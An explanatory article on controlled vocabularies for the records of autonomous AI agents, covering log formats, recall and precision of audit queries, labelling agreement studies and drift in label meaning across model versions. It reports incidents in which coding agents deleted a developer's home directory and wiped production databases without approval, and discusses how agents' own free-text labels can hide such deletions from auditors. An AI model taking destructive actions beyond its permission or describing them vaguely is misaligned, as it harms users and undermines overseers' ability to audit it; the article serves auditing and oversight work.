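# Controlled vocabularies for the records of autonomous AI agents

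## What agent records contain and what an auditor asks of them

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files, query databases and send messages. Agents leave records of this work, which people later search to find out what the agents did and how often. If ten entries describe the same kind of act in ten different wordings, a search for one wording finds only one entry. An old remedy is a controlled vocabulary, a closed list of permitted terms with stated meanings, kept by someone other than whoever applies the terms. Librarians use such lists to catalogue books by subject, and hospitals use them to code diagnoses. Agent records are a less settled case, because the program that did the work often also chooses the words that describe it.

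There is no agreed definition of "agent". Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, adopts a practical one, an AI system with tools that let it take actions. It also cites the programmer Simon Willison's definition, a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The loop produces the record. The model writes a request to use a tool, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model reads the result and writes its next request, until it stops.

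### From the run down to the single call

The outermost unit of a record is the run, or session, which covers everything from the moment someone hands the agent a task to the moment it stops. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) describes in detail what the record of a run could hold. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. This version expired on 29 August 2026 and was never binding, but it is a useful example because it defines a common format intended to hold the logs of several existing agents.

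One format for agent records starts with the run's identifier, the model and its provider, followed by an ordered list of entries. A message entry holds what the user or the model wrote. A tool-call entry holds the tool's name and the arguments the model passed to it, and a tool-result entry holds what the tool returned. A shared call identifier can link the two. A reasoning entry holds the model's written-out thinking if the provider exposes it, though some providers encrypt it. System-event entries record events outside the conversation, such as a session starting or a permission changing.

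If an agent is asked to free disk space on a database server, the record of its run might contain the user's request, some reasoning about which tables look unused, a call to a command-line tool that drops a table, a result with the status "success", and a closing message that the cleanup is complete. Only the arguments of the tool call show that a table was dropped.

### Fixed values and free text

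Some fields in this format accept only values from a short list. An entry's type must be one of six strings. The field for who wrote a piece of code takes "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown", and the error flag is true or false. Spelling differences therefore can't cause a query on these fields to miss an entry.

Other fields, such as the tool name and the topic label on a block of reasoning, accept any text. For the outcome of a tool call, Birkholz and colleagues suggest "success", "error" or "completed", but software that writes "ok" or "done" also conforms. They deliberately leave the types of system event "not enumerated in the schema" so that vendors can keep their own. Vendors may also add extra fields to any entry, under names they choose. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish structured metadata from largely unstructured contents,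 and they warn that records with the same structure may differ in meaning.

An operator may use those extra fields to have the agent label each action with its type, reason, risk, outcome and object. Without a list to choose from, the agent can make up its own term for each field. The agent that dropped the table might write "cleanup" for the action, "stale data" for the reason, "low" for the risk, "done" for the outcome and "the orders DB" for the object. These labels may all be sincere, but an auditor who searched them for "delete" would miss the action.

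In two incidents from 2026, the same model described serious deletions in different terms. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup, wiped it, and answered "Sorry, typo". Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that the model had mistaken a production database for a test one and said, in translation, that the database was destroyed and it was to blame. Both were messages to a developer, not labels in a log, but a free-text label field would have accepted either.

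### A question about deletions

A company might run several hundred software-maintenance agents that update packages, migrate databases and clear out old files, mostly without supervision. An auditor might ask its safety team how often an agent irreversibly deleted data without approval in the last twelve months. The worry is realistic, since *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) describes a coding agent that wiped a company's database in nine seconds.

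An audit query is a question like this one that someone asks of many records at once. To run it, the team has to find each part of the question in the records.

| Part of the question | Where the evidence lies | How free the wording is |
|---|---|---|
| in the last twelve months | timestamps | fixed pattern, but the field is optional |
| delete | tool name, arguments, the agent's own label | free |
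| data | a path or database name in the arguments | free |
| irreversibly | the state of the backups | often nowhere in the run |
| without approval | a user's message, a permission event, a ticket in another system | free, or absent |

The Birkholz format allows entries without a timestamp, and a query with a date filter will silently drop them.

The last two rows are harder. Whether a deletion is irreversible depends on backups that the agent may never have looked at, and the answer may come days after the run has ended. In Antipov's case the backups brought back only part of the data, and someone has to decide whether that counts as irreversible, and decide the same way every time. Approval raises a similar difficulty. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let the agent proceed without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750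 sessions do so in more than 40%. One auditor might treat that setting as standing approval for every deletion that follows, while another might say that nobody approved any of them, so the two would get very different totals from the same records.

The team also has to decide what to count. If an agent tries to drop a table, fails on a permission error and then succeeds, it has made two tool calls in one run and caused one loss of data. "How often" could refer to calls, runs or losses, so from here on each loss counts as one case, however many calls it took.

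### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a query performs. Recall is the share of relevant entries that the query finds, and precision is the share of the entries it finds that are relevant.

Suppose the company's records for the year hold a million tool calls, and reading them all would reveal 40 cases, each with one call that did the damage. The safety team can't read every call, so it searches for the label "data deletion" with a filter for missing approval, and gets 25 calls. Of these, 20 are real cases and 5 are something else, such as deletions that a backup fully reversed. The team reports 25 cases instead of 40. Its search has a recall of 50% (20 of the 40 real cases) and a precision of 80% (20 of the 25 results).

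In general,

reported count = true count × recall ÷ precision,

since the query finds (true count × recall) real cases, and these make up the precision share of everything it returns. Here that gives 40 × 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 25. The formula has an awkward consequence: a count can be right by accident. With recall and precision both at 50%, the team would report exactly 40, and half of its cases would be wrong. It also shows what a comparison between two years needs. The ratio of recall to precision has to stay the same in both. If a new model starts to write "cleanup" where the old one wrote "data deletion" and recall halves as a result, the reported number halves too (at equal precision), and the agents look twice as safe as they did.

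Precision is also easier to check than recall. To measure precision, the team reads the query's 25 results. To measure recall, it has to find the cases the query missed, and there are only 20 of those among almost a million other calls. A random sample of 10,000 calls from the remainder would contain, on average, 0.2 of them, so the team could do a spot check, find nothing and conclude that the query works.

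Investigating a single incident is much easier than counting all incidents of one kind. An investigator who knows that the orders database vanished on a Tuesday in March can search by date, server name or the text of the command. She needs only one hit, because it gives her the run's identifier, with which she can find all the run's other entries. If three searches miss and the fourth succeeds, she has lost a few minutes. In a count, every missed case makes the total wrong, and nothing in the result shows that cases are missing.

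Anthropic's study includes a count close to the auditor's. In a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by the company's customers, 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The study defined "irreversible" broadly enough to include an email to a customer. Sampling works well for actions that common, but it would work badly for 40 cases in a million.

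The labels in that study came from Claude, which read each call in its context. When the researchers checked the labels by hand, they found that "no human involved" was nearly always correct, but that Claude sometimes labeled calls as involving a human when none was involved. The "no human involved" class therefore had high precision but incomplete recall, and a count of unapproved deletions based on the same labels would be too low. The company also could not reliably link its customers' separate requests into sessions or tell real actions from tests. The auditor's question depends on both, because an approval may come several requests before the deletion, and wiping a test database is usually harmless.

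### The kinds of vocabulary

A controlled vocabulary is the simplest of several similarly named tools for keeping terms consistent. For the maintenance agents, it could be a list of a dozen action types in which "data deletion" is the only permitted term for removing stored data.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, adds a small controlled vocabulary of codes for types of AI system, so that the bodies that assess high-risk systems can state which types they are competent to assess. The vocabulary is closed, as only the European Commission may add, withdraw or move a code, but it is still ambiguous. Code AIH 0301 covers generative AI systems, including those built on general-purpose models. Code AIH 0401 covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". Most current agents run on general-purpose models, so they fit the description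 of AIH 0301 even though AIH 0401 explicitly names agentic AI. A scope note, a short text on what a term covers and what it leaves out, would settle which code applies.

A thesaurus, in the librarian's sense, is a controlled vocabulary with links between its terms. The links lead from synonyms to preferred terms ("purge: use data deletion") and from broader terms to narrower ones ("data deletion" to "table drop").

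An authority file does the same job for individual things, such as people, places or databases. One entry might list "orders-prod", "the orders DB" and "main database" as names for the same database, and give it a single accepted name.

An ontology is a formal description of what kinds of things exist and how they relate, which software can reason with. If it defines dropping a table as a kind of deletion, and every deletion as an action on a data store, a program can infer that a run that dropped a table belongs in the results when an auditor searches for actions on data stores, even though nobody labelled the run that way.

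A schema specifies which fields a record has, which are required and what type of value each takes. The Birkholz draft is a schema, so it can guarantee that every tool call has a name and that the name is text, but it does not stop two vendors from giving the same tool different names.

### Who asks, and what European law requires

Incident investigators mostly need to find one run quickly. Birkholz and colleagues point to NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, which sets deadlines of 24 hours for a first notification and 72 hours for an assessment. Safety teams need rates over months and across model versions to see whether a new model or permission rule has changed anything. Regulators may want a single run or long-term rates. The 2026 amendment lets the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, order the companies it supervises to retain data, give access to their systems and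 explain them. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation in "machine-readable format", which ensures that a computer can load the file but not that the meaning of its labels is clear.

Article 12 of the AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant for identifying risks and substantial modifications, for monitoring the system once it is on the market, and for the monitoring that its users carry out. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

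The article provides no common vocabulary. It does not list event types, define actions or outcomes, or specify a file format. aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, likewise finds no specific guidance in the Act on what data to record. Technical standards could still supply some of this, and lawmakers cited the delay in those standards as one reason for postponing the duty.

The logging requirement in Article 12 of the EU's AI Act was due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 12. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must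 comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An ordinary software-maintenance agent is probably not a high-risk system, so the company in the example may never have to provide these logs to anyone.

Even a company that is required to keep logs could be unable to answer the auditor's question. The Act's minimum retention period is six months, as Birkholz and colleagues note when they recommend at least twelve. A company that deletes its logs after six months will be missing half of the year the auditor asks about, whatever labels it used. If two companies keep everything, but one records deletions as "data deletion" and the other as "cleanup", both can satisfy Article 12, but a regulator who searches both sets of logs for "data deletion" will find only the first company's deletions.

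## How freely chosen labels scatter one kind of event over many names

People who have no list to choose from seldom pick the same word for the same thing. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied this problem for computer users, who often had to type the exact name of a command or file. In each of the five application areas they examined, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. They calculated that a system that accepts only its designer's word for something will fail 80 to 90% of the time in many common situations.

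The same team had already described four experiments of this kind in the Bell System Technical Journal's *Human Factors and Behavioral Science* (1983). In one, 48 secretarial and high-school students wrote instructions for a typist from text that an author had marked up for correction. The researchers kept only the main verb of each instruction. In the other three, 337 university students described everyday things so that someone else could guess them, 30 homemakers put items from a swap-and-sale list into categories, and 24 cooks gave keywords to recipes. For each experiment, the team calculated how often two people would give the same name and what share of answers the most popular names would cover.

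| What people named | Two people agree | Best single name covers | Best three names cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 text-editing operations | 7% | 15–16% | 37–38% |
| 50 common objects | 12% | 26–28% | 42–48% |
| 64 items for sale | 14% | 26–34% | 45–59% |
| 188 recipes | 18% | 31–36% | 58–67% |

(The lower figure in each range comes from choosing the names on half of the answers and testing them on the other half. The upper figure uses all the answers for both, which flatters the result.)

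For deletions, the students' favourite verb was "omit". They rarely wrote "delete", which is probably the first word an auditor would try.

Using a single labeller, or an expert one, doesn't help much. Each student encountered every kind of edit twice, but used the same verb both times in only 34% of cases. Expert cooks writing for other experts agreed 11% of the time, while novices writing for novices agreed 32%. Each group had only a few people, so the gap may be partly luck, but the experts showed no sign of agreeing more often.

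Libraries have the same problem. Bates (1996), in *Human, Database, and Domain Factors in Content Indexing and Access*, describes a 1954 study in which 340 library students suggested subject headings for six books. Most of the books were easy to classify, such as *The Complete Dog Book*, yet the students suggested an average of 62 different headings per book. Bates calculated that the most frequent heading accounted for 29% of the mentions. She adds that trained indexers still vary surprisingly widely when they work within a system of rules, so a controlled vocabulary is unlikely to remove the problem completely.

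### From agreement to recall

Agreement between two labellers translates directly into the recall of a search. Suppose the names for one kind of event occur with shares p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, which add up to 1. The chance that one labeller uses the first name is p₁, and the chance that a second labeller uses it too is also p₁, so both use it with probability p₁ × p₁. Adding up over all the names gives

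agreement = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

If the second person is instead an auditor who picks a search word the way the labellers pick names, she searches for the first name with probability p₁ and then finds a share p₁ of the events. Each name adds its own squared probability, so her expected recall is the same sum.

The company in the earlier example had 40 unapproved, irreversible deletions in a year. The names below are invented to show how its agents might have labelled those deletions freely, with the same level of agreement that the cooks reached with their recipes.

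| Label | Share | Deletions | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| cleanup | 0.30 | 12 | 0.0900 |
| data deletion | 0.20 | 8 | 0.0400 |
| purge | 0.15 | 6 | 0.0225 |
| drop table | 0.10 | 4 | 0.0100 |
| remove data | 0.10 | 4 | 0.0100 |
| wipe | 0.05 | 2 | 0.0025 |
| prune | 0.05 | 2 | 0.0025 |
| reset | 0.05 | 2 | 0.0025 |
| Total | 1.00 | 40 | 0.1800 |

Two labellers agree 18% of the time, and an auditor who searches for one label can expect to find 18% of the deletions. A search for "data deletion" finds 8 of the 40. A search for "cleanup", the best single label, finds 12, or 30%. Searching for the three most common labels finds 26, or 65%, and it takes six labels to reach 90%.

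The sum of squares lies between the square of the biggest share and the biggest share itself. So the recall of the best single word lies between the agreement and its square root, here 18% and 42%. The Bell System Technical Journal paper uses the upper limit because it is so easy to obtain. A company could have pairs of its agents label the same few hundred past actions, count how often the labels match, and learn the ceiling on recall for any one-word search without reading a million tool calls. The pairs would have to be as mixed as the agents that wrote the records, since two copies of one model may agree far more often than two different models do.

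Searches that combine several free-text fields miss more cases. If the auditor needs to match both an action label and a reason label, and her three best words find 65% of the cases in each field, the combined search finds only 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%. This assumes that an odd word in one field doesn't make an odd word in the other more likely. Agents' names for objects, such as "the orders DB", vary in the same way.

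When one kind of event is scattered over several names, counts of one name can still be compared between years if each name's share of the events stays the same. But someone who searches for only one name can't tell whether the shares have changed.

### More names for the same search

Furnas and colleagues proposed "unlimited aliasing", in which a system accepts every word people use, records what they meant by each, and offers the few most likely meanings when a word is ambiguous. According to the opening of their 1987 paper, which Durusau quotes on a blog, rich lists of aliases raised success rates three- to fivefold in simulations and direct tests.

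An auditor can borrow the idea by searching for every name she can find for a deletion. One difficulty is that the list never seems to be complete. In the experiment with common objects, even 15 names per object covered only 60 to 80% of the words people used. More than 340 words in those data occurred just once, and more data brought more new words.

Freely chosen labels also reduce precision. People in the text-editing experiment used "change" for all five operations, from deleting to moving, so a search for that word would return all five. If the company's agents also wrote "cleanup" on 300 routine removals of temporary files, a search for all eight names in the table would find the 40 real cases among 340 results, a precision of 12%. Someone looking up a command can pick from a short menu, but an auditor counting cases has to read all 340 results.

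But people can learn names they would never have chosen. The 1983 paper cites an earlier experiment in which arbitrary, unrelated command names did little or no harm to beginners learning a small text editor. Free choice causes the scatter, so a short prescribed list may work even if its terms aren't the first to come to mind.

### Three models label 13,210 issue reports

Language models also scatter their labels when they have no list to choose from. Johnston, Noei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LabelMate* on issue reports, messages in which users report a fault in a program or ask for a feature. They collected 16,500 reports from 30 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They gave the older 13,210 to three small open models: Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion.

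The model's instructions were to act as a maintainer of the project and write labels for the type and subject of each report. The labels were meant to be ones that could apply to other reports too. The prompt included examples of what to avoid, such as the name of a processor architecture, but no suggested labels.

| Model | Distinct labels | Labels per report | Distinct labels found on only one report |
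|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 5,925 | 2.72 | 60% |
| Llama | 8,020 | 4.94 | 62% |
| Qwen | 7,552 | 2.97 | 64% |
| All three together | 14,960 | 8.14 | 63% |

Together the models invented more distinct labels than there were reports. About 9,400 of these labels occur on a single report (last column), but they make up only about 9% of the roughly 107,500 labels the models attached in all (an average of 8.14 on each of 13,210 reports). Most of the time the models reused an earlier label. Synonyms among the frequent labels probably distort a count of common events more than the one-off labels do.

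The models also disagreed with each other about the same report. Of the 8.14 different labels on an average report, 2.49 came from more than one model and 5.65 from only one. The 2.49 is probably too high, because it equals the total of 10.63 labels the three models gave per report minus the 8.14 different ones, and that subtraction counts a label twice if all three models chose it. The 5.65 are not all different names for the same thing, because one model may have named the type of fault and another the part of the program it affects. The study therefore doesn't provide an agreement figure that can be compared with the 7 to 18% of the 1983 experiments.

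Simple spelling rules removed some of the variation. The researchers put all labels in lower case and replaced hyphens and underscores with spaces, which turned "Feature request", "feature_request" and "Feature-Request" into one label. Such rules can't merge "ui" with "user interface", or "enhancement" with "improvement", because nothing in the spelling shows that the meanings are close.

To remove these synonyms, Johnston and colleagues cut the 14,960 labels to 275 in three steps. They first dropped 8,788 labels that only one model had given to only one report. Software then clustered the remaining 6,172 by similarity of meaning into 529 groups, averaging about 12 labels each. The most frequent label in each group became its name, so "enhancement" replaced "improvement", "suggestion" and "proposal". Finally, two of the researchers reviewed the 529 names by hand and removed 254, mostly names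 of tools such as "java" and "redis".

The grouping depended on a setting that someone had to choose by eye. A looser setting grouped "regression" with "image processing", and a stricter one separated "segfault" from "segmentation fault", which mean the same thing.

Discarding rare labels first is sensible for a project that wants a tidy list, but it could harm an audit, since rare events are often the ones that matter and an unusual event is likely to get an unusual label. If one agent describes a lost database as "storage reset" and no other agent uses the phrase, this procedure discards the label before the search for synonyms begins.

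### The same models with a list to choose from

In another experiment, the three models had to choose labels from the list that the project's developers used. The researchers gave them the 3,290 newest reports and compared their choices with the labels the developers had assigned. They scored the match with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 if the two sets of labels are identical.

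Gemma and Llama both scored 0.35, and Qwen scored 0.43. When the software first looked up similar past reports from the same project and offered the model only their labels, scores rose to as high as 0.54 for Gemma, 0.50 for Llama and 0.55 for Qwen. Qwen reached 0.60, the highest score in the study, when it also saw the text of 19 similar reports.

A list of permitted terms standardizes how labels are spelled, but two labelers can still choose different terms for the same event. Qwen and the developers used the same list, yet Qwen's F1 against the developers' labels was 0.60, which means that about four in ten of its labels differed from theirs and it missed about four in ten of theirs.

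One of the researchers read 67 of the reports and found that in 24 of them at least one model had given a more technically detailed label than the developers had. In one report, a user asked for a way to run tests in parallel in Docker, which packages software in containers. The developers had labelled this "type: task". All three models, working from the full list, chose "type: enhancement" and "theme: containers". These labels are more informative, but the scoring counted them as errors. When given the labels on similar past reports, all the models switched to "type: task", though one version of Qwen also kept "theme: containers". Past examples make a model follow a project's habits, including the vague ones. An auditor may even prefer this, because consistent terms matter more for counting than descriptive ones.

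Johnston and colleagues then had the models relabel the older reports from the new list of 275 labels. They measured agreement between pairs of models with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was between 0.52 and 0.65, compared with 0.67 to 0.82 for a list of just four labels (bug, feature, question and documentation). The two results aren't strictly comparable, since the models could give a report several of the 275 labels but only one of the four. Still, they suggest that anyone who writes a vocabulary will have to trade detail against consistency.

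The study's main result is that Qwen labeled the newest reports with 89.84% accuracy, choosing from those of the 275 listed labels that similar past reports carried. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion parameters, read each report and the code change that resolved it, then judged whether each label "accurately reflects" the report. One researcher checked 80 of these judgments and agreed with 72. A second researcher agreed with the model on seven of the other eight.

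The judge seems reasonable, but its score is a poor guide to how well an audit query would work. It rated the developers' own labels 86.77% accurate, even though the models had matched those labels badly in the earlier experiment. Two labellers can both be accurate and still choose different terms. The judge also checked only the labels that were present, so a missing label would not lower the score. It had also approved every past label that Qwen could choose from, which gave this version an advantage over the others.

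In four projects outside the original 30, at least 65% of the general-purpose labels had a rough counterpart on the list of 275. Before comparing, the researchers removed labels that were specific to a project or did not describe the issue itself, which left 23 of the 96 labels for the image-processing library OpenCV. A general list may therefore need to be supplemented with project-specific labels.

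### Larger models and repeated runs

An issue report is a finished text that someone else wrote, while an agent labels its own action in the middle of a task. The models tested were also small, and Johnston and colleagues say that larger ones such as GPT-5 may behave differently. No similar count has turned up for the frontier models of 2026, or for the labels that agents write into their own memories. Two studies of other tasks give some idea of what to expect.

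*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compares the words that 19 models use to express a probability. It gives each model the same input five times and divides the number of different words by five, so the lowest possible score is 0.20, for a model that always uses the same word. GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.22, while a small Gemma model scored 0.59, or about three different words in five attempts. The scatter in LabelMate may therefore be partly a weakness of small models.

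*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name one example of a category, such as a tree or a tool, in a single word. In the 20 categories with comparable data on people, the most popular answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average and 36% of the people's. Oak made up 95% of the trees models named and 31% of the trees people named. By the arithmetic above, two of the models' answers picked at random would match at least 48% of the time, far more often than the names people gave in the 1980s.

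Naming an event is a different task from choosing an example of a tree, and the models' answers varied much more where a category has no obvious best example. Honesty, the most common answer for a virtue, accounted for only 23%. Slight changes in the question's wording also changed the answers. Diamond made up 30% of answers for "a gemstone" and 88% for "a precious stone" (in a run with 44 of the models). Two teams that describe the label field slightly differently in their prompts could get different labels from the same model.

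If frontier models do turn out to be this consistent, searches will still fail, but each one will find either nearly all the relevant records or almost none. For example, when every agent in a company runs on one model that always labels deletions "cleanup", a search for "cleanup" finds every deletion and a search for "data deletion" finds none. Average recall across possible search words may be no better than before.

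The result can then flip when the company changes its model. LabelMate labelled everything with the same three models, so it can't show change over time, but Parikh has some evidence. Over about three months, the answers of 41 models that were still in service changed no more than expected by chance. But the most common answer differed between DeepSeek's v3-0324 and its later v3.2 in 40 of the 96 categories.

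## How the same label comes to mean different things, and how to test for it

When a new model uses a new word for deletions, an auditor who reads a sample of the records can at least see the change. It is harder to notice when the word stays the same and the new model applies it to different cases. Suppose the old model called a deletion "irreversible" whenever it found no backup, while its successor uses the label only after a restore has failed. The company's count of irreversible deletions will drop in the month of the switch, even if its agents delete exactly what they did before. This is meaning drift, a change in the cases to which agents apply a label while its spelling stays the same. (People also redefine terms on purpose, but then somebody knows the date.)

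### What changes the meaning of a label

The best measurements of the effect of changing model versions come from models that grade texts, which is not quite the same as labelling their own actions. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had different versions of Claude and Gemini review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, using the same form and instructions. The form asks for a rating from 1 to 4, where 3 and 4 lean towards acceptance. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share rated 3 or 4 was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6, which is seven months older. Two Gemini versions differed by 53 percentage points on 60 papers.

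In a separate comparison on 57 papers, 25 fell below the line between 2 and 3 under the newer Opus and none rose above it. The two versions' rankings of these papers correlated at 0.73, so the order was largely the same and the main difference was where each version drew the line. Running either version twice on about two dozen papers moved only one paper across the line, so random variation can't explain the gap. A label such as "high risk" also depends on where a line is drawn on a scale, so its meaning is probably more likely to drift this way than that of "table drop".

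Some of the change happens before the model picks a rating. Guo removed the scores from the written critiques, then gave the critiques to a third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to rate. The share of favourable ratings was 35 points lower for the newer version's critiques than for the older version's. The newer critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, against 12 in the older ones. An agent that notices more risks may likewise write "high risk" more often, even if the term's definition hasn't changed.

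*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested five model version changes on student essays, and all five changed how severely the models marked. The largest shift was 133 points on a 1,000-point scale.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can make two copies of one model judge the same cases differently. Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, trained two copies of a small Qwen model on 150 examples each, with a different mix of labels for each copy. The copies then contradicted each other in 5.3% of their verdicts on new cases.

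A changed prompt can have a large effect on one model and none on another. When Guo replaced Claude Code's long system prompt with a single line, Opus 4.6's share of favourable ratings fell from 82% to 57%, while Opus 5.5 gave all 24 papers the same rating as before. Rewording a definition may have less effect. In *DRIFTLENS* (2026), three models labelled reasoning steps twice, using differently worded definitions of the same categories, and 80 to 89% of the labels matched. With identical definitions, 82 to 91% matched, so the new wording lowered agreement by only two to four points. Leaving out the definition is riskier. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports that the name of a concept alone can be enough for one family of models while another needs the definition. That is a problem for a company that changes supplier and keeps only its list of terms.

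A label's meaning can also widen when agents take on new kinds of task. If the maintenance agents start writing to customers, they may label a sent email "irreversible", and the yearly total will then count emails together with lost databases. We found no study that isolates this effect in agents.

Finally, agents copy from earlier entries. Many retrieve records of past tasks as examples, and *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that they tend to follow what they retrieve. An error in one record affects the next task, and the record of that task is then stored too. In the same paper, a driving agent performed better almost at once when its stored runs were replaced with correct ones. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a longer loop, in which an agent draws general lessons from its experience and a mistaken lesson affects later runs, from which the agent draws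 its next lessons. Both papers study errors in doing the task, but labels could spread in the same way. If an agent finds an earlier record that labels dropping a database table "low risk", it has a precedent for using that label the next time.

How fast all this happens in working agents is unknown. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives precise figures, such as detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions, but they come from a simulation of 847 workflows. They follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence of how often real agents drift.

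### Coined words on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social platform where AI agents post and reply to one another, sometimes using words they invented. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, followed its vocabulary for eight weeks and compared it with that of two human forums, Reddit and Taiwan's PTT. They represented each word by the words that tend to appear near it, then measured the distance between its representations in consecutive weeks (consecutive months for PTT). The average distance was 0.226 on Moltbook, 0.120 on Reddit and 0.111 on PTT.

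One of the coined words is "crustafarian", a follower of a religious movement that agents founded on the platform. At least 521 agents in more than 80 sub-communities adopted it. Its closest neighbours were at first "crustafarianism", "lorb" and "tenets", and later "moltatholic", "scripture" and "taoism". Another coined word, "moltspay", stayed in frequent use, but its neighbours changed from payment tools such as "agentpay" and "agentwallet" to unrelated software terms such as "cli". The researchers traced only a handful of words, but these two examples show that a word can spread widely or remain popular while its usage changes.

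Lin and colleagues also found that on the human forums, the size of a word's shift in one period helped predict the size of its next shift. On Moltbook, the order of the weeks made no detectable difference. They suggest that human communities build up conventions over time, whereas these agents run on fixed models and keep no memory between conversations.

That explanation is plausible, but the platform's youth may account for part of the result, since the eight weeks were its whole history. To check this, the researchers compared Moltbook with a new Reddit forum about coding with AI. The forum's week-to-week correlation was statistically significant but lower than Moltbook's (0.082 versus 0.167). Its words also moved about twice as far as Moltbook's, which the researchers attributed to the forum's rapid growth.

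An earlier study of the platform, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), found that individual agents changed only modestly and in no common direction. The two findings are compatible, because a community's word usage can shift when different members are writing, even if each member changes little. In a company's records, a label's meaning could change in the same way when a second team adds its own agents.

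Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, sampled Moltbook's feed for two months and found that several apparent patterns disappeared under controls such as shuffling the order of the samples. A more basic limit of all such studies is that a word's neighbours can change because the topic has changed, even when the word still applies to the same cases. An auditor can test meaning more directly by giving two labellers the same cases and comparing their answers.

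### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases to which both labellers give the same label. It can be high for a rare label even when the labellers often disagree about when that label applies. Suppose an old and a new model each examine the same 1,000 deletions and each label 40 of them irreversible, but only 20 deletions get that label from both. The models disagree on 40 deletions and agree on 960, or 96%. Yet half of the deletions that one model calls irreversible, the other calls reversible.

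Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Here each model uses "irreversible" 4% of the time. Two labellers who applied it at random at that rate would agree in 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.3% of cases. Kappa is therefore (0.960 − 0.923) ÷ (1 − 0.923), or about 0.48, which makes the disagreement much easier to notice than the raw agreement rate of 96%.

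Percentage agreement and kappa can rank the same labellers differently. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of people judged whether computer-using agents had fully completed their tasks. They agreed on 98.6% of one agent's runs, with a kappa of 0.86, and on 97.7% of another's, with a kappa of 0.88. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 90% for the first agent and 81% for the second. In Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues' *Annotrace* (2026), two models that labelled the same agent records agreed only 91% of the time, but kappa was 0.82 because chance agreement was about 50%.

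How well labellers agree on agent behaviour depends heavily on what they have to decide. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), two people sorted 20 published descriptions of agent behaviour, with a kappa of 0.87 when they chose among 10 broad actions and 0.72 when they chose among 46 narrower ones. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators agreed almost perfectly on the step at which a customer-service agent went wrong (0.91, on a version of kappa for more than two people), but their agreement on the category of the error was only "fair". In *ATBench* (2026), three annotators' labels for 50 unsafe runs matched the audited labels in 80 to 88% of runs for the kind of harm and in 60 to 72% for how the agent had failed.

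Practice and better definitions help labellers agree. The three experts in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) labelled failures in five rounds and reached a kappa of 0.85 in the last, although agreement stayed lower where they had to judge the agent's thinking instead of a file it left. In *DRIFTLENS*, pairs of models agreed on 34 to 48% of labels under the first list of categories and on 75 to 80% under a refined one.

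### How consistent trained indexers are

For decades, medical librarians have indexed articles in MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database, with a fixed vocabulary called Medical Subject Headings, which has more than 27,000 terms. *Indexing consistency in MEDLINE* (Funk and Reid, 1983) compared the terms assigned to 760 articles that had been indexed twice. It measured consistency as the number of terms both indexers assigned, divided by the number at least one of them assigned.

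| Kind of term | Consistency | Share of one indexer's terms that the other also chose |
|---|---|---|
| Check tags (species, sex, age group and the like) | 74.7% | 86% |
| Places | 56.6% | 72% |
| Other main headings | 48.2% | 65% |
| All headings together | 55.4% | 71% |

The last column is converted from the other figures by assuming that both indexers assigned the same number of terms. It is more useful for an audit because it approximates the recall of a search by someone who would have applied the term as the second indexer did. Searching by an ordinary subject heading, she would find about 65% of the articles she considers relevant. That is far higher than the 7 to 18% agreement among people who named things freely, though the tasks were different.

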